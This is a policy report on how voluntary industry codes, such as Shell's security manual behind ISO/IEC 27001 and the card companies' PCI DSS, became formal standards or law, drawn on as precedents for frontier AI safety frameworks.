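# Industry self-regulation that became formal standards: precedents for frontier AI

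## How a voluntary code becomes a standard

The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have written safety rules for themselves. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators, payment-card companies and stockbrokers did the same earlier. Some of their rules became law, others became contract terms, and some remained private programmes, enforced to varying degrees. These outcomes, and the reasons for them, are imperfect evidence of what may happen to the AI companies' rules.

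### The terms

Self-regulation means that an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members. American stock exchanges made rules for their brokers long before there was a federal regulator, and Clark and Hadfield (2020) point out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that public securities regulation grew out of those private regimes.

An industry code is a set of practices that an association or group of firms asks its members to follow. One example is Responsible Care, the chemical manufacturers' programme for managing hazardous chemicals. A consensus standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted through a process of open participation, balance of interests, comment and ballot. The ISO 9000 series on quality management is an example. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards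 it will apply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one in 2023 called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

In practice, these documents differ most in who can change them. Anthropic can rewrite its policy on its own, a trade association needs its members' support, and substantive changes to an ISO standard require a ballot of national standards bodies. A voluntary practice is codified when it becomes a consensus standard, a contract term, a licence or funding condition, or law.

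### How a standards body makes a standard

National standards bodies, not companies, vote in ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and in the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The bodies that take an active part in a committee are its P-members (participating members). The two organizations' joint directives set out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026).

The process starts with a proposal, which can come from a national body or from an international industry association with the right kind of liaison status, although the association gets no vote. A single company cannot submit one directly. The P-members normally have 12 weeks to decide. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, promise to provide experts for the work.

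A working group of those experts then writes the text. ISO describes them as independent experts, not delegates of their countries. The text usually goes to the whole committee as a committee draft for eight to sixteen weeks of comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". If there is sustained opposition, the committee's leaders must hear the objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them. The leaders may then go ahead even if the objectors still disagree, but the objectors can appeal.

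Next, all national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote on an enquiry draft over 12 weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The one-quarter limit is often harder to meet. If only 30 P-members vote and they split 20 to 10 in favour, the draft meets the two-thirds rule but fails because a third of the votes are negative. If ten other countries also vote yes, the negative share falls to a quarter and the draft passes. Negative votes without technical reasons are not counted.

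A final draft then goes out for a six-week vote under the same thresholds, and nobody can make technical changes at this stage. A committee can skip this vote if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical revision. At default lengths, the ballots and consultations alone take 38 weeks. ISO/IEC cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, subject to one extension of up to 12 months. The committee must review a first edition within five years of publication and confirm, revise or withdraw it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years.

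A committee can meet an urgent market need through a faster path, the Publicly Available Specification. It can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published, which makes industry codes obvious candidates. The chair can start the eight-week ballot, and approval requires a simple majority of the P-members voting. The committee must convert the specification into another type of document within six years, or the specification lapses.

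The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, finds that ISO, the British national body BSI, the UN's telecommunications agency ITU and the engineers' association IEEE all follow the same broad sequence, though the details vary.

### What US policy counts as voluntary consensus

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American National Standards and sets minimum rules for them. Its requirements (ANSI, 2025), still in effect in February 2026 (ANSI, 2026), let anyone with a direct and material interest take part. Standards developers must try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what they decided. The traditional test of balance for safety standards is that no single interest category, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the seats, so AI developers could hold five seats on a committee of 15. But a committee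 that fails the test only has to seek out the missing interests, and nobody has to examine whether one group dominated the process unless someone complains in writing.

Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 gives federal agencies a legal reason to consider how a document was developed. It requires them to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-unique standards in regulation and procurement, unless doing so would conflict with law or be impractical. An agency that uses a government-unique standard instead must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). This preference was OMB policy before Congress made it law.

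In the current version of that policy, Circular A-119, OMB (2016) defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes:

- openness, so that interested parties can take part without discrimination and can see how the process works;
- balance, with a broad range of parties and no single interest dominating;
- due process, which includes published procedures, adequate notice, time to review drafts and a fair way of resolving conflicts;
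- an impartial appeals process for procedural complaints;
- consensus, in the sense of general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

One company writes each frontier safety framework, so the framework does not come from a formal standards process. A code that several developers agreed among themselves might have an appeals procedure, but it would still not meet the requirements for openness and balance.

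Whether a code can become a standard also depends on its subject matter. OMB's definition of a standard includes test methods, procedures and management-system practices but excludes institutional codes of ethics. Under that definition, a protocol for testing a model's ability to help with a cyberattack could become a standard, but a company's statement of values could not. OMB also advises that test methods will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. Decisions about how much risk is tolerable depend on those less objective factors.

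*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between principles and rules. A principle might require frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to evaluate them under a named protocol. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin mainly with principles, partly because many safety practices are still nascent. If they are right that these practices are nascent, a standards committee would at first have little settled practice to write down.

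OMB lets agencies use other private standards where no suitable consensus standard exists, so an industry code can become part of a regulation without going through a ballot.

### How a code gains force

A consensus standard is binding only when something outside it requires compliance. When a standards body adopts a text, it gives the text stable wording and a procedure for revision. In the United States, adoption also gives federal agencies a reason to consider the text.

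A standard often comes from a customer. Clark and Hadfield describe how Nike, Apple and Walmart use supply contracts to impose rules on workplace safety and child labour, and can fine suppliers or end their contracts for breaking them. Such contracts vary widely in strength. After the 2012 fire at the Tazreen garment factory in Bangladesh and the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building there, American retailers including Gap formed an alliance that wrote safety standards for its members' supply contracts and inspected the factories. European retailers including H&M signed a stronger accord, whose safety commitments could be enforced by arbitration and whose board included union representatives.

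Trade associations can make a code a condition of membership, and certifiers can refuse a certificate to a firm that fails an inspection. This works best with a third-party audit, in which someone other than the firm and its customer checks compliance. Expulsion penalizes a firm only to the extent that membership was valuable to it, and an association that doesn't check compliance attracts free riders, firms that benefit from the code's reputation without following it.

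Government agencies can do the same by making compliance with private rules a condition of a permit, contract or grant. The penalty for not complying is the loss of permission or money, so the rules apply only to those who need one or the other.

Incorporation by reference goes further, because a law or regulation makes an outside document binding by citing it. Clark and Hadfield cite a California regulation that requires every repair shop that services car air conditioning to have refrigerant-identification equipment meeting a Society of Automotive Engineers standard. Incorporation saves the regulator from drafting its own text, but it can limit public access to the rules, since private bodies often hold copyright in texts that the public must obey. Commenters on OMB's circular disagreed over whether all such texts should be free online. A 2014 rule requires federal agencies to summarise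 the documents they incorporate and explain how people can obtain them. OMB also wants agencies to keep these references up to date, because the private body may revise its standard while the regulation still cites the old edition.

A statute can also give power to the private rule-maker. FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers, is the standard example of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry. In the strong form, a public agency supervises the SRO.

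Clark and Hadfield object to self-regulation mainly because it lacks political accountability. They grant that industries often regulate themselves in response to politics, usually to ward off legislation, but no public body formally oversees the result. The routes described so far differ greatly in how well they answer this objection. An agency that incorporates a standard has chosen the text and can be made to defend that choice, while a retailer that writes a code into its contracts isn't accountable to voters.

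### Negligence law

Courts can give a code weight even if no one has decided to codify it. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and courts often look to industry practice to decide what was reasonable. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, cites a South Carolina appeal court that in 2000 endorsed the view that industry standards are "often highly probative". A federal court in Florida held in 2012 that advisory guidelines were admissible but not conclusive.

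Following industry custom does not guarantee that a company will win a lawsuit. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because it weighed the cost of a receiver against the cost of the lost cargo. An AI developer that followed a weak industry framework could lose on the same reasoning. Fryc adds that compliance has not always protected manufacturers in punitive-damages cases, for instance when a manufacturer knew of a remaining risk and failed to warn of it.

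Both works claim more than these cases support. Kierans and colleagues hold that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law, and Fryc describes the main ones as turning into de facto legal requirements. The precedents concern a school district, a cruise line, car makers and a tugboat. They give good reason to think a court could measure an AI company against a voluntary standard, but no court did so in these cases. Negligence law also applies only after someone has been harmed, which is a serious limit when the harm might be a catastrophe.

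Legislators can reduce the uncertainty with a safe harbour, a provision that protects a firm from liability if it follows a named standard. Fryc reports that Texas gives AI companies an affirmative defence if they comply with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards institute, or with another recognised framework.

### Six questions for each precedent

The precedents come from industries with little in common, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

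1. What triggered the code? It may have been an accident, a scandal or the threat of legislation. Clark and Hadfield observe that industries have an incentive to organise early in order to shape regulation they see as inevitable. A code with that origin may weaken once the threat recedes, unless there is a regulatory backstop, a public authority able to impose rules if the private ones fail.
2. Who wrote it? ANSI's one-third limit gives a rough measure of how far the regulated firms controlled the drafting.
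3. Who checks compliance? The answer may be the firm itself, its competitors, a customer, a third-party auditor or a government inspector.
4. What happens to violators? Some codes have no sanction at all, while others can cost a firm its right to do business.
5. Where did the text end up? A regulator may copy a code, cite it, or take its central idea and write something new. In other cases the code never leaves private hands.
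6. Did safety improve? A count of members or certificates cannot settle this. It takes a comparison with the years before the code or with firms outside it, and for rare disasters even that may tell little. If a disaster strikes once in thirty years on average, about seven decades in ten will pass without one even if the code does nothing.

### The bias in the sample

The precedents that follow attract attention partly because they were codified. Codes that firms quietly dropped leave fewer records, and few people study them. Not every precedent here is a clear success, since Responsible Care stayed largely private and its results are in dispute, but even that code lasted for decades, so the sample still favors codes that survived.

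Looking only at codes that became binding can greatly exaggerate the effect of accidents, as an invented example shows. Suppose industries wrote 100 codes and 10 became binding, 9 of them after an accident. Someone who looked only at those 10 would conclude that an accident almost guarantees codification. Now suppose that 45 of the other 90 codes also followed accidents. Then 9 of the 54 codes that followed an accident became binding, or one in six, compared with 1 of the 46 that did not. Accidents would still make codes much more likely to become binding, but most codes written after one would remain voluntary.

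For frontier AI, the useful figure is the one in six, the chance that a code with a given history becomes binding. We cannot estimate it from successful cases alone. Those cases can show, step by step, how codification worked, and they sometimes allow a comparison within one industry before and after a rule became compulsory.

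## ISO/IEC 27001: from one company's security manual to an international standard

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, which means protecting data and computer systems from theft, loss and tampering. A group of British companies and the UK's Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) began writing the text in the early 1990s. According to a common account, they started from an internal security manual at the oil company Shell. If so, this is the closest precedent for one AI developer's safety framework becoming a consensus standard. Any force the standard has comes mainly from customers and auditors.

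The text changed its name and number several times:

| Year | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Code of practice by the DTI, BSI and seven companies | Guidance |
| 1995 | BS 7799, later called Part 1 | Guidance, now a British standard |
| 1998 | BS 7799 Part 2 | Requirements that an auditor can check |
| 2000 | ISO/IEC 17799, based on Part 1 | Guidance, now an international standard |
| 2005 | ISO/IEC 27001, based on Part 2 | Requirements that an auditor can check |
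| 2007 | ISO/IEC 27002, a new number for ISO/IEC 17799 | Guidance |

### How much came from Shell

The DTI and its partners wrote the 1993 code in response to a rising number of security breaches, according to *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016), which draws on interviews with 14 people involved in the standard and its certification. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) names the seven companies as BOC, BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank, Nationwide Building Society, Shell and Unilever.

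So there is good evidence that Shell belonged to the group, but less that the code began as a Shell document, which is plausible but not established. TechTarget's *David Lacey*, a short profile of one of the site's contributors, credits Lacey with drafting the original text behind BS 7799 and lists Shell among the organisations whose security he managed. Contributors often supply such profiles themselves, and this one doesn't specify whether Lacey wrote the text as a Shell manual or as a draft for the group. BSI credits the seven companies together.

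Even if Shell did supply the draft, six other companies, a ministry and BSI all contributed to the code before it became a British standard. ISO then received a national standard, so the case does not show that a standards body will adopt one company's document directly. Most of the seven companies were also in different businesses, which probably made sharing a security manual easier than it would be among rivals.

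The British government did not make the code binding. In December 1993 a member of parliament asked ministers whether they had written the code into their contracts with computer suppliers. An education minister replied that commercial organisations had developed it for their own use and that it did not specifically address official information (Hansard, 1993). The trade minister, whose department had sponsored the code, welcomed it as a practical guide but said that his department took the security requirements in its tenders from central government standards and best practice (Hansard, 1993).

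### Guidance and requirements

The code listed advisable controls, more than 100 by BSI's count, including staff vetting, locked buildings, passwords and plans for keeping a business running after a failure. Each firm was supposed to choose the ones that suited it.

An auditor can do little with a code that only lists what a firm *should* do, because a firm that decides otherwise has not broken any rule. NIST, the US standards institute, found in *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002) that the international version had no detailed conformance specifications and could not support a certification programme like the one for ISO 9000, the quality-management standard.

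BSI had already dealt with this problem in Britain. In February 1998 it published Part 2 of BS 7799, a specification that used "shall" where the code of practice used "should". Its requirements applied to the management system. A firm had to decide what the system covered, assess its risks, select controls and keep records that someone else could check. Part 2 didn't make every control compulsory, which would have forced small firms to adopt measures they had no use for.

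If a firm's staff carry laptops, the code of practice might advise the firm to encrypt them, while the specification requires it to assess the risk of a lost laptop and record what it decided to do. If the firm recorded a decision to encrypt every laptop and the auditor finds ten unencrypted, the firm has failed to follow its own system. If the firm considered the risk and accepted it under its own criteria, the auditor may have no grounds to object.

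This design made the standard usable by banks, shops and telephone companies. It also causes the standard's main weakness, because each firm decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. ISO and IEC have used the same form for other subjects, including AI in ISO/IEC 42001.

### The ballot of 2000

BSI submitted only the code of practice, as revised in 1999, to ISO and IEC. It used a fast track that sends an existing national standard straight to a ballot of national bodies, without the working-group drafting and committee comment that new standards normally go through.

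In Enterprise Systems Journal's *Evaluating the New ISO 17799 Standard* (2005), Michael Rasmussen of the research firm Forrester said that every G7 country except Britain voted against the draft, and that it passed because it was popular among smaller countries. Each national body has one vote, regardless of the size of its economy. Rasmussen was speaking five years after the vote and gave no tally. If he was right, and if the one-quarter limit on negative votes applied then as it does now, the draft needed at least 18 votes in favour to pass despite those six votes against.

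Rasmussen listed objections to the wording, the focus on large centralised organisations, the lack of guidance on managing risk, and conflicts with some countries' laws, including privacy laws. According to SC Media's *ISO 17799*, critics also complained that the fast track left little opportunity to resolve conflicts with existing standards.

Some national bodies objected more to the document's status as a standard. Alicia Clay, a NIST official on the committee that edited the text, said in CIO's *Standards für IT-Sicherheit* that many of them would happily have accepted it as a technical report. A technical report carries less weight than a standard, and people don't usually talk about conforming to one. Clay also thought the text read more like a report.

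ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2000 without first settling these disputes. A working group with one German and one British editor began revising it soon afterwards, and the United States strongly supported a major revision. The new edition came out in June 2005, still as a standard rather than the technical report that some bodies had wanted. It added guidance on outsourcing, security incidents, software patches and mobile devices. The old edition had called for risk assessment without explaining how to do one, so the new edition referred readers to another ISO standard on the subject. Rasmussen thought that the revision had dealt with the weak areas while keeping most of the original structure.

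The fast track gave the British code international status quickly, but the objectors had to wait four and a half years for a text that addressed their criticisms. That delay was tolerable for voluntary guidance, but it would have been harder to accept if regulators had already made the 2000 edition binding.

Part 2, the auditable half, took longer to become an international standard. In November 2002 NIST reported that the joint committee of ISO and IEC had no plans for an international version. ISO and IEC published one in 2005 as ISO/IEC 27001, seven years after BSI's original. The latest edition dates from October 2022, according to ANSI. Its annex has 93 controls, down from 114 in the previous edition, according to *ISO 27001*, a guide from the security firm Bright Defense.

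### What a certificate shows

A firm that wants a certificate hires a certification body, such as Lloyd's Register, to audit its management system. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that the certification body is competent. According to IAF, for years the international association of accreditation bodies, those in different countries recognise one another's work and base their checks on a common standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The audit is therefore done by a third party, although the firm chooses and pays the auditor.

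The certificate attests to fairly little. Bureau Veritas, a certification body, certified that it had audited IBM's management system and found it in accordance with ISO/IEC 27001. The certificate describes the activities the system covers and refers to a Statement of Applicability dated May 27, 2026, a document in which a firm lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out others. A customer therefore needs the statement to learn which controls IBM uses.

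A certificate may cover only part of a company, so a breach elsewhere would not contradict it. Because firms set their own criteria for acceptable risk, two firms with the same certificate can have very different levels of security. The certificate is evidence that a firm has a working process for finding and treating risks, and that an outsider has checked that process.

### A stricter audit that failed

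In April 1998 the British government launched a second, more demanding certification scheme, c:cure, which examined each auditor. Under the ordinary route, the accreditation body approves the certification company but not its individual auditors. The DTI put £1 million into c:cure and expected firms to prefer the more rigorous certificate.

The certification scheme fell short of its targets. A former DTI official told Silva and colleagues that it aimed to issue 20 to 30 certificates in its first year and 60 in its second. By November 1999 it had approved 11 auditors, four provisionally, and it issued three certificates that year. It had issued ten in total by July 2000, and the steering committee ended the scheme in October.

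The ordinary certificate was cheaper than c:cure, and UKAS could not stop certification bodies from issuing it. Foreign standards bodies had no reason to support a purely British scheme, and one country refused outright. Two certification bodies complained that they were losing money on the auditor examinations. BSI had a conflict of interest because it sold the ordinary certificate while one of its units managed c:cure.

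Silva and colleagues conjecture that firms would have adopted c:cure widely if the government had required it. That seems likely, since a requirement would have removed the cheaper option. Their evidence that the cheaper rival caused the scheme to fail is weaker. In a 1998 survey of 1,000 British organisations, only a quarter had heard of BS 7799 and 5 percent planned to seek certification at some stage, so c:cure might have struggled even without competition. Still, when buyers accept either of two certificates, firms have little reason to pay for the harder one. A voluntary scheme for auditing AI developers would face the same pressure if a lenient auditor's approval counted as much as a strict one's.

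### Growth, effects and who asks for it

Certification to the international standard grew steadily. ISO (2009) counted at least 9,246 certificates in 82 countries and economies at the end of 2008, and ISO (2017) counted 33,290 for 2016. GlobalSTD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) reports 96,709 certificates covering 179,877 sites for 2024. ISO has since released its survey for the end of 2025 (Global ACI, *ISO Survey 2025*, 2026).

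These figures are only roughly comparable. The 2024 count comes from an international database that certification bodies do not have to use, according to *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* by the German accreditation body DAkkS, so the true total may be higher. A tenfold increase over 16 years is still much too large to be explained by differences in counting.

Certificate counts don't show whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches. Researchers have mostly studied what happens when a firm announces a certificate, but a share-price reaction, for example, measures investors' expectations, not the firm's security. Breaches are harder to study. Careful firms may be more likely to seek certification, which would make the standard look effective even if it did nothing. Other firms may seek it because they have just had a breach, and firms with better monitoring may detect and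 report more incidents. A convincing study would need to follow similar firms before and after certification, using breach data that doesn't depend on what the firms choose to disclose.

Demand for certificates seems to come largely from business customers. Service providers held 94 percent of them in 2008. Daily Tribune's *Converge secures ISO certification for information security* (2026) reports that Converge, a Philippine broadband company, believes its new certificate helps it serve outsourcing companies and financial institutions with strict data-protection requirements. The article does not report that any of those clients required the certificate.

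Governments can also compel compliance. In *Circuits of Power*, Smith, Winchester and colleagues (2010) studied a government organisation that had to comply with a formal information-security standard. Silva and colleagues' stronger examples concern ISO 9000, which Singapore required of large construction firms that wanted to register for public-sector projects.

Some customers require their suppliers to follow the standard but not to be certified. A security officer at a British bank told Silva and colleagues that the bank did not need its partners to be certified, because its contracts obliged them to match BS 7799 or an equivalent and let the bank audit them. The payment-card companies also used contracts, on a much larger scale, to enforce their own security standard, PCI DSS.

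## PCI DSS: card-security rules enforced by contract

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a list of security measures for every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The card companies wrote it, and they own the body that maintains it. Merchants follow it mainly because their contracts with their banks require them to. Three American states have also written all or part of it into law, but no recognised standards body has ever put it to a ballot.

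### Four programmes become one

Visa's American arm began requiring compliance with its Cardholder Information Security Program (CISP) in June 2001, according to Fuel Oil News' *Credit Card Data Security*. MasterCard started its Site Data Protection programme the same year, and American Express and Discover had their own programmes. A shop that accepted all four cards had four sets of security rules to follow. O'Reilly's *PCI DSS*, a guide to the standard, describes the overlap as a heavy burden on merchants and their payment processors.

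In December 2004 the card companies replaced their separate requirements with a common text. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), version 1.0, carries a Visa copyright notice, although PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)* (2012) traces the content to both Visa's and MasterCard's programmes. MasterCard therefore accepted a document whose copyright belonged to a direct competitor, and the evidence for this is better than it is for the Shell manual behind ISO/IEC 27001. Visa and MasterCard had a practical reason to agree, since the same shops and banks dealt with both.

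The text has twelve requirements, whose subjects have changed little since:

1. Maintain firewalls and other network controls.
2. Replace default passwords and insecure settings.
3. Protect stored card data.
4. Encrypt card data sent over public networks.
5. Protect systems against malicious software.
6. Develop and maintain secure software.
7. Restrict access to people who need the data for their work.
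8. Identify each user and authenticate them.
9. Restrict physical access.
10. Log and monitor access.
11. Test security regularly.
12. Maintain a security policy.

Most PCI DSS requirements are much more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 27001, which lets a firm accept a risk if it records the decision. A merchant that cannot meet a PCI DSS requirement for a legitimate technical or business reason must use a compensating control instead.

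In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard and approve assessors. The Council invited merchants, banks and equipment vendors to join as participating organisations (*Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security*, 2006), which can comment on drafts and elect a board of advisors. That board had 64 members in 2025. But according to the Council's *Founding Members* page, the five founders share ownership and governance equally, so the Council would fail the federal government's balance test for consensus standards bodies.

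The founders merged their rules, but each brand still runs its own compliance programme, and the Council takes no part in enforcing the standard. ATM Marketplace's *PCI security council draws fire* (2006) reported that Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, criticised this arrangement within two weeks of the launch because each brand would enforce the rules differently.

### How the rules reach a shop

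Two banks stand behind a typical card payment. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the acquirer is the bank that collects the money for the merchant. The card brand has contracts with the banks and usually none with the merchant, so its rules travel in steps:

1. A bank that wants to handle Visa payments agrees to Visa's operating rules, which make it responsible for its merchants' compliance with PCI DSS.
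2. The bank writes the same duty into its contract with each merchant.
3. The merchant passes the duty on to any outside firm that handles its card data.
4. If the merchant fails, Visa charges the bank, and the bank recovers the money from the merchant.

Visa had this chain in place before PCI DSS. *Visa U.S.A. Cardholder Information Security Program (CISP)*, an audit document circulating by 2003, made the merchant's bank financially responsible for the merchant's compliance. It also told merchants to bind their contractors to the programme and to hire an independent security firm to check their own compliance.

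Under the rules on Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* page, the acquirer must pay every assessment (Visa's word for these charges) and must not say that Visa has imposed it on the merchant. The acquirer can still pass the charge on if its contract with the merchant allows it, and the merchant has no contract with Visa under which to object.

On 1 October 2007, Visa began charging American acquirers $25,000 a month for each of the largest merchants that had not shown compliance, and it planned to charge $5,000 a month for each such merchant in the next tier, according to Electronic Payments International's *Many merchants are slow to meet*. The share of second-tier merchants that were non-compliant fell from 85 percent in December 2006 to 57 percent before the charges for that tier began, which suggests that the deadline and the prospect of paying were already having an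 effect.

The card brands could do this because few merchants can afford to refuse cards, and a merchant that loses its acquirer can no longer accept them. Whether anyone has similar power over AI developers is a separate question.

### Levels, questionnaires and assessors

Every merchant that takes cards must comply with the standard, but merchants do not all have to prove it in the same way. Visa's *Compliance Validation* page separates the duty to comply from validation, in which a merchant demonstrates that it does. Visa sorts merchants into four levels by the number of Visa transactions they process in a year:

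| Level | Visa transactions a year | What the merchant files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Report on Compliance by an assessor or internal auditor |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire, attestation and quarterly network scans |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Same as Level 2 |
| 4 | Other merchants below 1 million | Usually a questionnaire, on terms the bank sets |

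The filing duties for the first three levels come from *What is my data security compliance level*, a help page from the payment company Zum Rails. A Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) is a person or firm that the Council has trained and approved to audit merchants against the standard. The merchant hires and pays the assessor. In a self-assessment questionnaire, the merchant reports on its own compliance, but an approved outside vendor must run the network scans.

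Sorting merchants this way let Visa cover most of its traffic by pressing the banks of a small number of firms. In 2007 about 1,200 merchants in Levels 1 and 2 accounted for roughly two-thirds of Visa's transactions. Much less is known about the rest. ATM Marketplace's *Visa says PCI compliance with large merchants is high, smaller merchants lag* (2009) reported that Level 4 made up 99 percent of Visa's American merchants and about 32 percent of its volume. Large merchants were approaching full compliance by then, but Visa published no figures for Level 4 and called compliance there "moderate".

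### One merchant's costs

Suppose a clothing chain handles 8 million Visa transactions a year, which puts it in Level 1. It must produce a Report on Compliance every year, and its bank is responsible to Visa for the chain's compliance. If the chain doesn't file a report and Visa charges its 2007 rate, the bank owes $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, and will probably pass the cost on to the chain.

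Now suppose that thieves steal 500,000 card numbers from the chain, so the issuers have to replace the cards. InfoLawGroup's *Minnesota's "Plastic Card Security Act"* (2007) gives an alleged cost of $20 to $50 per card, so replacement would cost $10 million to $25 million, before any fraud losses, lawsuits or forensic work. If Visa's rules or a state law made the chain pay, even the lower figure would equal 33 years of fines.

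If the chance of such a breach is 3 percent a year, the expected cost of replacing cards at the lower price is $300,000, the same as the fines in an ordinary year. If the chance is lower, the fines are the larger expected cost, and they arrive every month. A manager who thinks a breach is improbable may therefore still pay for an audit to stop the fines. The report is enough to stop them, whether or not the systems stay secure after the assessor leaves.

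### What three states wrote into law

Minnesota was the first state to put a PCI DSS rule into law, in May 2007, after thieves stole data on a reported 45 million cards from the retailer TJX. The Minnesota Legislature's *Access Devices; Breach of Security* does not mention PCI DSS, but it adopts the standard's ban on keeping the most sensitive card data after the bank has authorised a payment. The ban covers the security code, the PIN verification number and the full contents of the magnetic stripe. A merchant that breaks it and then suffers a breach must reimburse card issuers for replacing cards, closing accounts and refunding fraudulent charges.

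Nevada went much further in 2009. Its law requires merchants that do business in the state to comply with the current version of the whole standard, "as adopted by the PCI Security Standards Council or its successor organization" (FindLaw's text of the statute). The title of InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) indicates that the law also protects merchants that comply from liability.

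Nevada's law cites the current version of the standard, so it doesn't point to a superseded edition. But this lets the Council, which five card companies own, change what the law requires without any state official's approval. Fox Rothschild's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard Comes to Nevada* (2009) also identified a practical problem in that the law tied compliance to dates in the standard or from the Council, but at that time the card companies set the deadlines themselves.

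A Washington State law that took effect in July 2010 makes compliance with PCI DSS a defence against liability. Under the law, large businesses, payment processors and vendors can be liable for the cost of reissuing cards after a breach. Hunton's *Addition to Washington Breach Law Imposes Retailer Liability in Payment Card Breaches* explains that the law applies to businesses with more than six million card transactions a year, the same number that Visa uses for Level 1. A firm is not liable if the data were encrypted, or if an annual assessment had validated its compliance within the year before the breach. Hunton adds that the second protection holds even if the assessor's approval is later revoked.

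Washington's rule and Visa's can therefore lead to opposite outcomes for the same breach. Visa may waive its assessments if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach, whereas in Washington a clean report from the previous autumn is enough to protect the firm. The state's approach gives firms certainty and a strong reason to buy an annual assessment, but it also protects a firm that let its security lapse a week after passing one.

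### How many merchants stay compliant

The longest series of compliance figures comes from Verizon, the telecommunications company, which also sells PCI DSS assessments. Its assessors often do a draft assessment some months before the final annual one, and Verizon counts the organisations that have every applicable control in place at that point. Nearly all of them had passed an earlier annual assessment. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives these results:

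| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Earlier compliance rates were also low. Verizon's first two reports found full compliance rates of 22 and 21 percent, according to Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry's Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low* (2011). The rate for 2014 was 20 percent.

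Between 2019 and 2023 the share of organisations with a perfect score fell by half, but the average organisation was missing fewer controls, so the table does not show a collapse in security. A firm loses its perfect score if it fails even one of hundreds of checks. Verizon attributes part of the 2023 drop to the work of moving to a new version of the standard.

The sample size also varied widely from year to year. American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* reports that the 2019 figure was based on 334 assessments in 60 countries. Verizon's 2023 compliance rates, both overall and for each of the twelve requirements, are consistent with a sample of about 63 organisations, in which 14.3 percent would be nine firms. The 2022 rates are consistent with a sample of about 34.

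The 2020 rise in compliance is partly due to a change in which organisations took part. Verizon's *The State of PCI DSS Compliance* (2022) reports that the share of data from organisations in the Asia-Pacific region, which do far better than others, grew from 9.3 percent to 23 percent. If that share had stayed the same, the overall compliance rate would have risen from 27.9 percent to about 36 percent, roughly half the reported gain.

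Still, it is hard to explain away the finding that, in every year but two, most of the organisations had fallen out of full compliance since their last audit, and these were firms that pay for professional assessments. A firm's annual compliance report describes its security around the date of the audit and is weaker evidence about the other eleven months.

### Certified firms that were breached

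Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, disclosed in January 2009 that intruders had stolen card data from its network. Prosecutors later said that more than 130 million card numbers had been stolen from Heartland and several retailers. An assessor had certified Heartland as compliant in April 2008. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, told the magazine *CSO* that the assessors' audits had been of no value. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach, and a Visa executive said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time it was breached.

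The retailer Target lost data on about 40 million cards in late 2013. Its chief executive said it had been certified as meeting the standard that September, roughly two months before the theft began. In December 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota still let the banks that had issued the cards pursue claims of negligence and of violating the state's card law, as vLex's *Issuer Banks' Claims In Target Data Breach Litigation Survive Motion To Dismiss* reports. That law has no exception for certified firms. The judge also held that Target owed the banks a duty of care.

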